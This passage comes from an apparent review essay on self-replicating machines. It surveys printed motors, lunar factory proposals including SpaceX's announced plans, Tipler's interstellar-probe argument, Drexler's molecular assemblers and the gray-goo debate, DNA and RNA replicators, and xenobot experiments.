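Ellery considers the electric motor decisive for production closure. RepRap could print its plastic parts but not its motors. A 3D printer is essentially a frame with motors, as are lathes, drills, pumps and rovers, so a printer that also made motors could in principle make most of the other machines.

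Several early attempts failed to produce a useful motor. One used wires of a metal that shrinks when heated, but rough printed plastic caused too much friction. A version in aluminium and steel worked, but turned only about once a second because the wires had to cool between pulls. Ellery then went back to ordinary electromagnetic motors. *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025), from the same group, describes the first motor that the team considers fully printed. It gives the motor's speed as 700 revolutions a minute and calls the motor "too inferior for practical utility".

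The motor's copper coils were the main problem. Printable plastic filled with copper overheated at 3.4 volts, while the motor needed 12. The team instead used a cutting machine to make ribbons from copper foil. Narrower ribbons broke, so the team made them five millimetres wide, which left room for only 17 turns around each pole, compared with 95 on an earlier rotor with ordinary wire. To isolate the effect of the coils, the team also copied a commercial motor using a printed rotor and magnets but normal wire. The copy reached 54% of the original's speed. Drawing wire through a die, as factories do, would therefore probably help more than better printing.

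The motor is also further from a lunar one than its name suggests. It required three printing methods and assembly by hand. Its magnets contained neodymium, although Ellery had concluded in 2016 that the Moon has too little neodymium and similar elements for high-performance magnets. The group has built another motor with more coils in place of the magnets, but those coils were ordinary wire. Nobody has yet built a motor that combines printed coils, lunar materials and useful power.

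Ellery and Metzger disagree about electronics. In Metzger's plan, industry on the Moon makes chips by the fifth generation. Ellery rules this out for a self-replicating machine because a chip factory costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 complicated processes. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) proposes vacuum tubes instead, arranged as neural networks to avoid the bulk of a conventional processor. Tubes are much easier to make than chips, but the ENIAC's 20,000 tubes and their supporting equipment weighed many tonnes and did less than a pocket calculator. A replicator that relied on tubes would need people on Earth to do most of its thinking. Ellery's objection to chip-making seems strongest against Metzger's cheaper version, in which a chip factory would have to fit into an industry of 156 tonnes.

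### What SpaceX has announced

On 8 February 2026 Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, wrote that the company had "already shifted focus to building a self-growing city on the moon". Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026) quotes him as saying this could take less than ten years, compared with more than 20 for Mars. The same month he claimed Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, would be the first von Neumann machine. When asked in June whether SpaceX should build a self-replicating spacecraft, he answered that "a legion of Optimi combined with solar panels" would be the first von Neumann probe, according to The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026).

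SpaceX's filings for its share sale that month describe a more limited plan. As The Next Web's *‘I know this sounds totally nuts’* reports, the company intends to build lunar factories that make large satellites for AI computing. The factories would extract aluminium, titanium and silicon from the soil and receive chips and other light parts from Earth. An electromagnetic launcher would throw the finished satellites into space. The company hopes to begin deploying its orbital computing network as early as 2028, presumably with satellites built on Earth.

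A satellite factory on the Moon would be a replicator only if it also made the mining robots, refineries and machine tools for another factory. Musk's "self-growing city" implies this, but none of these statements includes a parts list, a closure figure or a doubling time. The claim about Optimus has a similar gap, because Optimus robots with solar panels would still need mines, a metal refinery and a source of chips. Metzger cites a Fanuc factory in Japan where robots built about 50 other robots a day and could run unsupervised for a month, but they used parts that other factories had made.

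Only the transport part of these plans has clear spending behind it. SpaceX is developing Starship, a very large reusable rocket, and The Next Web reports that this spending caused an adjusted loss in the company's space business in the second quarter of 2026. The lunar factories are a stated intention in formal documents for investors, but not a funded construction project. So far, Musk has only talked about the self-growing city and the von Neumann machine.

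In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX warns that its forward-looking statements involve risks and uncertainties, "many of which are beyond our control", and that investors should not rely too heavily on its estimates of future markets. Companies routinely include such warnings, and these cover the whole business, so they are not an admission that the lunar factories are unlikely. They do mean that SpaceX has promised investors nothing about when, or whether, the factories will exist.

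Engineers who spoke about the plan disagreed mainly about its timing and difficulty. Jim Cantrell, who worked with Musk on rockets in 2001, called it "pure insanity" but thought the raw materials were there and the factories feasible. He expected the factories to need nuclear power to get through the two-week lunar night. Jaret Matthews, a former SpaceX engineer who now runs the lunar rover company Astrolab, stressed the extreme temperatures and the abrasive, electrically charged dust, which clings to solar panels. Ryan Westerdahl, also formerly of SpaceX, said Musk is usually "off by a few years". The comments in The Next Web are about building factories on the Moon, a much easier goal than building factories that reproduce.

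SpaceX's plan addresses one weakness of NASA's design, which was that nobody needed a million tonnes of material in space. A company that wanted a vast number of computing satellites would need it. Metzger suggested in 2016 that computing might move off the Earth because of its growing demand for energy. The satellites would send down only data, so nobody would have to pay to bring the product to Earth. The plan could therefore succeed commercially with incomplete closure, as long as rockets could deliver enough chips.

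### Probes that copy themselves at other stars

Spacecraft travelling between the stars cannot import anything from home. In 1929 Bernal proposed self-reproducing habitats to keep people alive on such journeys, but he paid little attention to exponential growth. Growth was the point of the machines that the computer scientist Michael Arbib proposed in 1974. According to *More Recent Developments*, they would carry a message outwards in all directions and reproduce as they travelled. A radio signal weakens as it spreads over a larger and larger sphere, but the machines would keep a constant density by increasing in number.

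The number of machines only has to quadruple each time the distance doubles, because the area of a sphere rises with the square of its radius. Arbib described them as reproducing each time they travelled a constant distance, which would soon produce far too many. They would have to travel farther between copyings as they spread. Each copying would also require material, which is scarce away from stars.

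In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler used self-copying probes to argue that no other intelligent species capable of interstellar communication exists. The argument has five steps:

1. A species that communicates between stars will eventually develop a self-replicating universal constructor.
2. It will send such machines to other stars. One probe makes all the resources of a new system available, and it never becomes obsolete, because its makers can radio it instructions for their latest inventions.
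3. The probes and their copies will spread through the Galaxy in much less time than the Galaxy has existed.
4. If such a species had arisen long enough ago, its probes would therefore be in the Solar System by now.
5. They are not here.

The third step is the easiest to defend. The Galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would cross it in 10 million years. Stopping for 1,000 years every ten light years to make copies would add another 10 million. The total of 20 million years is a tiny part of the Galaxy's age of more than 10 billion years. Ellery cites an estimate that the typical civilisation, if there are others, would be 1.7 billion years old.

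The argument also works if only one civilisation launched one successful probe, so explanations such as lack of interest or lack of money have to apply to every civilisation.

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that the machines would be so dangerous that any prudent civilisation would prevent anyone from building them. According to Ellery, they calculated that the probes would consume the Galaxy within 150 generations, over about a million years, leaving some 10⁴⁷ of them to cannibalise each other. That number is far too high for large probes, since the Galaxy contains enough mass for only about 2 × 10³⁷ of them at 100 tonnes each. But producing that many would take only 124 doublings, so Sagan and Newman's worry doesn't depend on the higher figure.

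Ellery answers that replication can stop, as the extinction of species shows. Designers could protect the probes' instructions with error-correcting codes to keep the probes from evolving, and could limit the number of generations. If some probes did evolve into predators, predator-prey models suggest that the two populations would rise and fall without dying out, so Tipler's question would remain.

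A limit on the number of generations is a good answer to the claim that the probes must run out of control, but it creates another difficulty for Tipler, because a civilisation may choose a low limit. Twenty doublings would produce about a million probes, enough to reach only one in 100,000 of the Galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars. Visiting them all would take 37 doublings. A cautious civilisation could therefore explore a large region without ever reaching the Solar System.

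Newman and Sagan also argued in 1981 that civilisations might spread slowly, because they would settle new worlds only as their populations grew. Ellery replies that probes would not have to wait for crowding at home and would move on as soon as they had copied themselves. This reply is right for probes sent to explore everywhere, but it doesn't settle whether anyone would want to send them, which is the second step of the argument.

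Tipler's last step is weaker than it looks, because people have hardly searched the Solar System, which is large enough to hide a few dormant machines. Ellery argues that traces of mining on asteroids would be difficult to distinguish from natural damage, and that visitors might have preferred the Moon as a manufacturing base. Nuclear reactors there could have left unusual ratios of isotopes. Ellery also suggests looking for buried gifts, perhaps a universal constructor left in exchange for the materials used, though this is pure speculation.

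The first step depends on engineering that nobody has completed. If self-replicating factories turned out to be impractical, the absence of probes would be very weak evidence about who else exists. Ellery's confidence that such factories are nearly within reach is therefore also a reason to take Tipler's argument seriously. Even then, the argument would show at most that no civilisation had built such probes early enough and let them spread this far. There could still be intelligent species that never left their own planet, or that are no older than ours.

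### Resources, survival and exploration

Resources are the main reason given for most of the lunar plans. Metzger and colleagues worry that the Earth cannot supply enough energy and minerals for everyone to live in an industrial economy. They propose solar power satellites that beam energy down, and Ellery adds sunshades to cool the planet. Metzger concedes that power from satellites launched from Earth would cost more than power from solar panels and batteries on the ground. The case for replication is that machines in space could make the satellites much more cheaply. The argument is sound in principle, but solar panels and batteries are also becoming cheaper and do not require decades of development on the Moon first.

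Metzger and colleagues also warn that the first nation to control a self-expanding industry in space might keep its lead forever, because every later starter would be behind on the same exponential curve. Fear of that outcome could persuade a government to pay for a programme that made no commercial sense. It would also encourage rivals to hurry, leaving less time to test whether they could stop the machines.

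An industry meant to ensure human survival needs much fuller closure than one meant for trade. A lunar factory that imports its chips could still earn money, but if a catastrophe on Earth ended the deliveries, it would stop growing and eventually stop working. Metzger argues that a Mars colony that depends on Earth would not protect humanity against the loss of Earth. He wants robots to build a self-sufficient industry and make Mars habitable before large numbers of people rely on it. Ellery notes that, over much longer periods, any species has to leave its star or die with it. The physicist Max Tegmark has suggested that probes could build human beings on arrival, so that nobody would have to make the journey.

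Ellery also cites an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that survival is a reason to settle space quickly. If the local supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ people, about 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for each second that settling it is delayed. This persuades only those who count people who will never exist as a loss. It is also a poor reason to take risks, because a mistake that prevented settlement altogether would lose far more potential lives than a delay. Ellery acknowledges that the probes would need capable AI, and that the AI's makers would have to restrict what else it could do.

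With self-replicating probes, the sender pays only for the first one, because later probes are built from local materials. But each probe must build its copies without spare parts or timely advice, at a star whose planets nobody has examined closely. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) identifies adapting the probe's design to local resources as the main challenge for its AI, since different ores require different mining and manufacturing. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) also calls for mining and manufacturing methods that work for many kinds of component. Ellery's list of materials, by contrast, fits one well-studied kind of lunar soil.

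A self-expanding industry might also make the probes less necessary. Metzger mentions a proposal for many linked telescopes around the Sun that could see a small car on a planet 100 light years away. Robots could build the telescopes near enough for people to repair, and the pictures would show the planet as it was a century earlier. A probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would take 10,000 years to reach the same planet.

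## Molecular assemblers and DNA structures that copy themselves

A lunar factory needs many materials and a different machine for almost every job. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed building with molecules instead. A few simple chemicals could supply most of the atoms, and one kind of tool could put them together in many ways. In *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2023), a later edition of his 1986 book, Drexler describes all technology, from chipping flint to machining aluminium for spaceships, as arranging atoms, and argues that people still use primitive methods to do it.

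Drexler called his tool an assembler. Its arm would hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on the object it was building, so that the two bonded only there. Using mechanical force to bring molecules together in this way is called mechanosynthesis. In ordinary chemistry, molecules meet at random in a liquid or gas. Freitas and Merkle point out that Drexler did not claim assemblers could build everything that could exist.

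*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reports that Drexler's 1986 book described machines that could build with absolute precision and no pollution, give people something close to immortality, and open the solar system to settlement. The medical reasoning was that illness and ageing are disorder among the body's molecules, which small enough machines might correct. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, also expected diamond-like building materials with 50 times the strength-to-weight ratio of titanium, and material abundance for everyone on Earth.

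### Why one assembler is useless

A single assembler would make very little material. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) describes a basic assembler with two arms and about 70 million atoms. Each arm, built to Drexler's design, would place about a million molecules a second. If each placement added one carbon atom, the assembler would take about 800 million years to make a gram of diamond.

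A kilogram contains about 5 × 10²⁵ carbon atoms, so making one in an hour would require

5 × 10²⁵ / (2 × 10⁶ × 3,600) ≈ 7 × 10¹⁵ assemblers.

Seven quadrillion assemblers would weigh only about 12 grams, but nobody could build that many one at a time. If each could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, a figure Drexler used as an illustration, reaching that number from a single assembler would take 53 doublings, or about 15 hours.

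Freitas and Merkle argue that each generation of microchip plants costs more than the last partly because a microchip plant cannot make another one. An assembler made only of materials it can handle could copy itself, so it could be as cheap as its products. Bowyer had the same hope for his printer, but the assembler would have full production closure and would not need an owner to put its parts together.

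### The argument with Smalley

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. In a 2001 article, Smalley argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms involved in a reaction. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit around the reaction site. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

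Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003 with three further letters. He wrote that no proposed assembler had such fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so a machine only has to position the molecule. Enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he argued that enzymes work in water and so cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. He also asked where the assembler would get its enzymes, and how it would detect and replace damaged ones.

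Drexler answered that he had a factory in mind, not an artificial cell. Conveyors and positioning devices, rather than random motion in water, would bring the molecules together. Keeping molecules apart until they were needed would prevent most unwanted reactions, and chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site could do the work of a solvent. He calculated that such a machine could carry out a million steps a second about as reliably as a computer switches its circuits. If a reaction gave the wrong product, designers would change the conditions or choose something else to make.

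In his last letter, Smalley compared this to making two people fall in love by pushing them together. He wrote that molecules pressed against each other will react, but usually not in the way one wants, because the right reaction requires many atoms to move along a particular path. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably.

Smalley was wrong about water, since chemists had found in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water, and factories grow silicon crystals without it. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* quotes a 2004 letter in which Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse that part of Smalley's argument. The Foresight Institute went too far when it also claimed that Smalley had conceded the central scientific issue. He had agreed that enzymes can guide reactions, but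 not that a dry machine could.

His doubt about the list of reactions was a much stronger objection, since Drexler could answer it only with calculations. There was a little experimental evidence by then. In 2003, researchers in Osaka used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put atoms back, by mechanical contact alone. This showed that some reactions of this kind are possible, but moving one kind of atom is still far from building another microscope.

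Smalley also objected to the effect of these ideas on the public, telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently read 30 essays about nanotechnology by Houston schoolchildren. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating "nanobots" were possible, and most of the children were deeply worried about them.

### Gray goo

The fear of "gray goo" came from Drexler's own book, in which he warned that artificial "bacteria" able to digest almost anything could spread on the wind and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The term refers to replicators that outcompete living things without having any value themselves.

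Freitas made the first systematic estimate of how fast this could happen. He started with a single 70-million-atom replicator that copies itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them down, it and its copies would turn all the usable carbon in living things into replicators in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. He then considered what would slow them down.

Distance limits how fast replicators could spread. Replicators drifting on the wind from a single point would take about a month to cover the Earth, but an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced points could reduce that to 40 minutes. Scarce elements could also slow replication. Drexler's published designs for molecular machine parts contain 4 to 8% sulphur, while living things contain about 0.2%, so waiting for sulphur could make each copy take 19 to 41 times longer. A designer might avoid this delay by using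 less sulphur.

Heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumed that building each kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules, and calculated how fast the last doubling could go without warming the Earth beyond a given temperature:

| Rise in the Earth's average temperature | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months |
| 19°C | 4 months |
| 39°C | 7 weeks |
| 92°C (water boils) | 12 days |

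Replicators that worked faster would produce enough heat to cook the material they consumed. Freitas concluded that people would have many months to respond to slow replicators and could detect fast ones by their heat.

These periods look several times too long on Freitas's own figures. He assumes that the last doubling releases 5 × 10²³ joules, but estimates elsewhere in the paper that burning every living thing on Earth would release only about 10²³. Replicators could get the rest from sunlight, but sunlight warms the Earth whether or not they use it. Using the lower figure shortens the 19 months to about four.

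The heat would also build up late in the replicators' growth. With a copying time of 100 seconds and a limit of 19°C, they would not have to slow down until they weighed 50 million tonnes, by which time they would have completed most of their doublings.

Freitas's airborne replicators would leave even less time. They would be specks of dust about half a micrometre across, made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen from the air, and powered by sunlight. Growing from a single speck, they would block 1% of the sunlight after 1.85 days and cover the whole sky after two days. Existing instruments could detect the dimming about three and a half hours before the specks began to shade each other and growth levelled off. Much better dust monitors might extend the warning to about 14 hours.

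To counter the dust, Freitas proposes launching 88,000 tonnes of tiny robots from a million places to drag fine nets through the atmosphere. The robots would not replicate, so somebody would have to make them all beforehand, presumably by molecular manufacturing. The computer scientist Bill Joy, whose 2000 essay in *Wired* had brought these fears to a wide public, called such a shield "outlandishly dangerous". Freitas's limits show that gray goo could not be instantaneous, but the reassuring part of his conclusion depends on defences as advanced as the threat.

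A better reason for calm is that the replicator would be extremely hard to build. Freitas and Merkle quote a list of five abilities it would have to combine in one tiny package:

- moving around
- protecting itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light
- storing and reading its own plans
- breaking down all sorts of material into simple ingredients
- building copies from them

Factories do not need most of these abilities, so nobody would develop all of them by accident. Outside this group of researchers, Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* also called visions of gray goo "probably wide of the mark". These arguments do not rule out someone building gray goo on purpose.

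### Replicators that depend on people

NASA's 1980 team worried that nobody could guarantee the behaviour of a replicator that could change its own instructions. Nanotechnologists tried to avoid the problem by designing replicators that could not survive or change without help. After a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, the Foresight Institute drew up voluntary guidelines stating that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The guidelines discourage but do not forbid evolution within manufacturing systems and mutation outside sealed laboratories.

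One of the guidelines recommends encrypting a replicator's description to prevent it from evolving. Von Neumann's replicator can evolve because some changes to its description still produce working offspring. With suitable encryption, a single wrong character would make the decoded plan unusable, so a faulty copy would fail. Other recommended safeguards include a built-in expiry date and dependence on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature.

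In their 2004 book, Freitas and Merkle called a replicator "inherently safe" if it cannot survive mutation, cannot evolve, and does not compete with living things for resources. They prefer to keep the building instructions outside the machine. In this "broadcast architecture", a central computer sends instructions to a vast number of simple constructors at once, for example as pressure waves through the surrounding fluid. Each constructor carries out the current step without storing the plan, and stops when the signal stops. Freitas and Merkle compare the constructors to ribosomes, which follow instructions sent from the cell nucleus. Their assembler would also feed on simple hydrocarbons such as acetylene or butane rather than on plants or animals.

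Designers of lunar factories want as much closure as possible, but Freitas and Merkle's design deliberately gives up closure of information and material, relying on outside sources for both. This makes the design simpler, because the constructor does not have to copy a computer or a memory. Relying on outside sources also protects well against accidents, but not against people who choose to build a different design.

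Freitas and Merkle therefore wanted a legal ban on replicators that are not inherently safe, but opposed a ban on the whole field. They argued that a general ban would fail, and would mostly stop the responsible groups who might develop defences. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) similarly warns that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. Freitas and Merkle's narrower ban would be just as hard to enforce against determined offenders, but it would leave others free to work on defences.

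Governments showed little interest. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines. According to Freitas and Merkle, the final law called only for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible, although chemists had already demonstrated it.

### Factories in place of free-living assemblers

By 2004 Drexler was arguing that free-living replicators were unnecessary. The Foresight Institute explains that his first proposals concentrated on self-replication because he had based them on biology, and that he later moved away from it for technical reasons. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that small replicators that carried their own plans and found their own food would be needlessly complicated and inefficient.

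They preferred a factory in which every machine stays in its place. Freitas and Merkle describe a version that Drexler published in 1992. It takes in small organic molecules and makes objects of about a kilogram in about an hour. The smallest machines join molecules into tiny parts, larger machines join those into bigger parts, and so on through ten stages. Jacobstein says a machine taken out of the factory would be as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket.

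This is a good answer to gray goo, but it does not eliminate self-replication. The factory would contain an enormous number of molecular arms, and something has to make them. Drexler's reply to Smalley lists "more nanofactories" among the products, and the word "exponential" in the 2004 title refers to the same kind of growth. The design does prevent replication without people, since each factory would need a supply of purified chemicals, power and instructions.

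A contributor to a Foresight Institute discussion suggested dividing the work between two machines. One would make standard "nanoblocks" from molecules, and the other would assemble the blocks into products. The second machine would do perhaps a tenth of the work and would be fairly easy to build entirely out of blocks, so it could copy itself. Giving the first machine the same ability might take 100 times as much machinery. Like the robots that assemble copies of themselves from ready-made modules, the second machine would depend on parts made elsewhere. This might also be the safest arrangement, because whoever supplied the blocks could stop the machines from multiplying.

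Phoenix and Drexler still wanted a ban on anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine, but they were more concerned about weapons, because these would be easier to make and attract more investment. The change of emphasis came too late to help the field's reputation. In a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler complained that a misreading of the book had made molecular manufacturing taboo in the United States for a decade.

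### DNA patterns that copy themselves

Nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory. The replicators that chemists have made at the molecular scale are mostly chains and patterns of molecules that act as templates for their own copies. IEEE's *Self-replicating Machines* mentions two kinds: folded DNA structures, and ribozymes, which are RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions.

The best-developed DNA replicators come from New York University, where the chemist Nadrian Seeman and the physicist Paul Chaikin used DNA as a building material. A strand of DNA binds to another strand with the complementary sequence of bases, so a short loose strand on the edge of a structure can attach it selectively to another structure. Heating separates the strands without damaging them.

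In 2011 Tong Wang, Seeman, Chaikin and colleagues copied a row of seven small DNA tiles. Each tile bound a complementary tile from the solution, and the bound tiles joined to form a second row. Heating separated the two rows. Because the second row was a complement of the first, the team used it as the template for a third, which had the same sequence as the original. This showed that the pattern could pass through two generations, but people had to carry out each stage, and the number of copies did not yet grow exponentially.

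Exponential growth came in 2017, when Xiaojin He and colleagues in the same group used larger tiles of DNA origami. To make such a tile, chemists mix one long strand with a couple of hundred short ones that fold it into shape. The replicator is a "raft" of two tiles joined side by side, and it copies itself in a cycle of cooling, light and heat:

1. In the cool solution, hooks on the raft catch two loose tiles and hold them next to each other.
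2. Ultraviolet light welds the two tiles together, by creating permanent bonds between strands along their shared edge.
3. Heat releases the new raft from its parent. The hooks let go, but the weld holds.
4. When the solution cools again, both rafts catch new tiles.

The team reported more than seven million copies after 24 cycles. Perfect doubling would have given nearly 17 million, so the population grew by a factor of about 1.93 per cycle. If no rafts were lost, about 7% of the attempts to make a copy produced no copy. That figure does not measure errors in the copies, but there is little to copy wrongly because the raft's only information is which two tiles belong together.

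The rafts work much like Penrose's wooden blocks, with heat in place of shaking. Like the blocks, they have zero production closure, since people make every tile. They are safe by Freitas and Merkle's standards because copying requires origami tiles and a programmed ultraviolet lamp, which no natural environment provides.

Seeman and Chaikin's group mainly wanted to evolve new materials. They hoped to let many varieties multiply and select those with useful properties, rather than work out the best structure in advance. The 2017 experiment included a first test of selection, using two kinds of raft whose hooks responded differently to acid. By changing the acidity, the group could determine which kind took over. In 2019 the group made cross-shaped tiles that stacked on a parent like the rungs of a ladder, so each parent produced four to eight or more offspring in one cycle.

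In 2021, Feng Zhou and colleagues demonstrated mutation. They started with rafts of tiles A and B, which doubled in every cycle, and arranged for them to occasionally produce a raft of tiles C and D by mistake. In conditions where the C-D rafts quadrupled every cycle, they took over in about six generations. That is about the expected speed, since a twofold advantage per cycle becomes a 64-fold advantage after six. The experiment shows that a mutant can arise and take over, but because the experimenters designed both the mutant and its advantage, it does not show that the system can find anything its designers had not thought of.

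The group has also moved closer to Drexler's idea. In 2023 it described a DNA robot about 100 nanometres across that picks up separate parts, folds to bring them into position, holds them while ultraviolet light welds them, and releases the product. The robot can build a different three-dimensional structure as well as copy itself, which makes it a very limited maker-replicator. But it handles prefabricated pieces of many thousands of atoms each, and an outside program of heat and light controls every step.

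As a manufacturing method, this kind of copying has the same weakness as the robots made of ready-made modules. Someone who wanted many identical rafts could give the tiles matching edges and let them pair up without a template. Evolution is the better reason for the research, because selection works only if offspring inherit their parents' pattern.

### RNA that does its own joining

The most notable molecular results of 2025 and 2026 come from RNA research into how life began. A ribozyme that could copy RNA, including itself, might have been the first replicator. Unlike a DNA raft, it would form the chemical bonds in its copy without an ultraviolet lamp.

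One long-standing obstacle is that a new RNA strand sticks to its template too firmly for either to be copied again. Even if heat separates them, they usually rejoin before a ribozyme can copy them. In 2025 James Attwater, Philipp Holliger and colleagues in Cambridge, England, got around this with building blocks three bases long. Acid and heat separated the strands, and the blocks then coated them and kept them apart. After the team neutralised and froze the mixture, the ribozyme joined the blocks in the liquid left between the ice crystals. Repeating the cycle made short RNA sequences multiply exponentially, though not yet the whole ribozyme.

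In 2026 Edoardo Gianni, Holliger and colleagues reported QT45, a ribozyme only 45 bases long that can make both its complementary strand and a copy of itself. These two steps make up a full replication cycle, but the team carried them out separately. Each had a yield of about 0.2% after 72 days, so the ribozyme is still far from replacing itself. When it made the complementary strand from a random mixture of building blocks, it got 94.1% of the bases right. At that rate, if errors are independent, only about one full-length strand in 15 would be free of mistakes (0.941⁴⁵ ≈ 0.065). When the ribozyme made the copy of itself, the team supplied only the building blocks needed for that sequence.

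QT45 holds small molecules in position and bonds them in a specified order, as Drexler wanted an assembler to do. It works in the kind of wet chemistry that Smalley thought unavoidable, and it can make only RNA.

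## Xenobots, clusters of frog cells that gather cells into copies

Unlike the tiles in a DNA raft, which do very little until somebody cools, lights or heats them, living cells stick together, turn into tissues and grow moving parts by themselves. The roboticists Sam Kriegman and Josh Bongard and the biologists Douglas Blackiston and Michael Levin, from Tufts University and the University of Vermont, used loose frog cells as the supplied parts of a replicator. Their 2021 paper, *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, reports that small clusters of frog cells can swim around a dish and push loose cells into piles, and that some of the piles become swimming clusters too. "Kinematic" means that the parent makes its offspring by moving material around rather than by growing and dividing.

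The clusters are called xenobots, after the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. Some of the first ones, which the same four researchers described in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, moved using heart muscle. The ones that replicate use cilia, tiny hairs that beat against the water. To make one, Blackiston cut a cap of tissue from the top of a day-old embryo and left it in a mild salt solution, without altering the cells' genes. The tissue, which would normally have become mostly skin, closed up into a ball of about 3,000 cells and grew cilia over the next few days. The ball swims for 10 to 14 days on energy stored in the egg, then falls apart.

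### Twelve parents in a dish

Each round of replication took about a week:

1. The team separated tissue from 30 embryos into single cells and spread these over a dish six centimetres wide, at 25 to 150 cells per square millimetre.
2. They put 12 adult clusters in the middle and left the dish alone for 20 hours. The clusters happened to push some of the loose cells together as they swam, and those cells stuck to each other.
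3. They moved the piles to a clean dish for five or six days. A pile of 50 cells or more could grow cilia and start to swim.
4. They put the 12 largest offspring among fresh loose cells and began again.

Loose cells with no parents in the dish never formed offspring at any density Kriegman and colleagues tried, so the parents' swimming was necessary. They also kept the dish still and switched off the microscope lights, because heat from the lights caused slight currents in the water.

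In four of the first five trials, the parents produced offspring but the offspring produced none. In the other, which had the most loose cells, there was a second generation but no third. The offspring became fewer and smaller with each generation, until they were too small to swim. A replicator's copies must be able to make further copies, so strictly speaking only the trial with a second generation showed replication.

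### Searching for a better parent

Each round took a week and contamination was a constant risk, so the team could not test many designs in the laboratory. They wrote a simulation in which clusters and loose cells were made of small elastic cubes, and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for parent shapes that would keep replication going for longer.

The algorithm started with 16 random shapes. It put nine copies of a shape into a simulated dish with 1,262 loose cells, let them move about at random, and turned any pile of more than 108 cubes into an offspring. The offspring then went into a fresh dish. When replication stopped, the shape received the score

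f = g + s/p,

where g is the number of generations it achieved, s is the size of the largest pile at the end, and p is the 108-cube threshold. A shape that managed two generations and then a pile of 54 cubes would score 2.5. The fraction matters early on, when most shapes produce no offspring, because it lets the algorithm favour those that come closest. Each shape then produced one randomly altered copy, and the algorithm added one new random shape. It compared designs in pairs and deleted any that was both older and worse than its rival, until 16 were left. The preference for newer designs kept the search from settling too early on one family of shapes.

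Kriegman and colleagues ran the search 49 times. The best design that Blackiston could build was shaped like a thick letter C. He flattened young clusters under a weight for three hours, let them develop for another day, and cut the opening with a hot wire and forceps. In the dish, the opening trapped loose cells and carried them along, as in the simulation.

| Parents | Loose cells per square millimetre | Generations of offspring |
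|---|---|---|
| Round, four trials | Under 150 | 1 in each |
| Round, one trial | 150 | 2 |
| C-shaped | 61 | 2, then a fungal infection ended the trial |
| C-shaped | 61 | 3 |
| C-shaped | 91 | 4 |

The average rose from 1.2 to 3 generations. Kriegman and colleagues call this an increase of 250%, but 3 is 250% of 1.2, so the increase is 150%. Tufts Now's *In a First, Scientists Create Tiny Multicellular Organisms That Can Replicate* (2021) mentions "at least five generations" of offspring, one more than the paper reports.

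Eight trials are very few, and the team took extra precautions against fungus in the last two. The effect is probably still real, because the C-shaped parents did better than the best round ones despite having fewer loose cells to gather. Adding cells would not have produced the same improvement, since tripling their density hardly changed the size of the round parents' offspring.

But the C shape helps only in the first round, because surface tension pulls the piled cells into round offspring. Later generations still shrink, but the first offspring are larger, so it takes more rounds before the clusters are too small to swim. Across the eight trials, the size of the first offspring was strongly correlated with the number of generations (a rank correlation of 0.93).

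The algorithm also found wall arrangements that helped round parents replicate, and shapes that could replicate in a cluttered dish by moving above the clutter. These results come only from simulation.

### Whether this is replication

John Timmer, science editor of *Ars Technica*, objected that the clusters do not make true copies of themselves. According to Pioneer Works' *These Robots Are Self-Replicating. Or Are They?*, he thought the team had only improved a way of getting moving clusters to organise other cells "into smaller clusters". Some developmental biologists complained that the clusters were an old preparation under a new name. They call the ball of tissue an animal cap and have known for decades that it grows cilia and moves.

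The team replies in *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2022), an essay in which each of the four writes separately. Blackiston concedes much of the second complaint. He writes that the simplest xenobots are animal caps and behave predictably, "like wind-up toys". He claims no new discovery about frog development, but he thinks the use of this known behaviour as a building material is new, including the carved shapes and the mixtures of skin and muscle. He describes the replication itself as fragile and says the experimenter has to adjust several conditions carefully.

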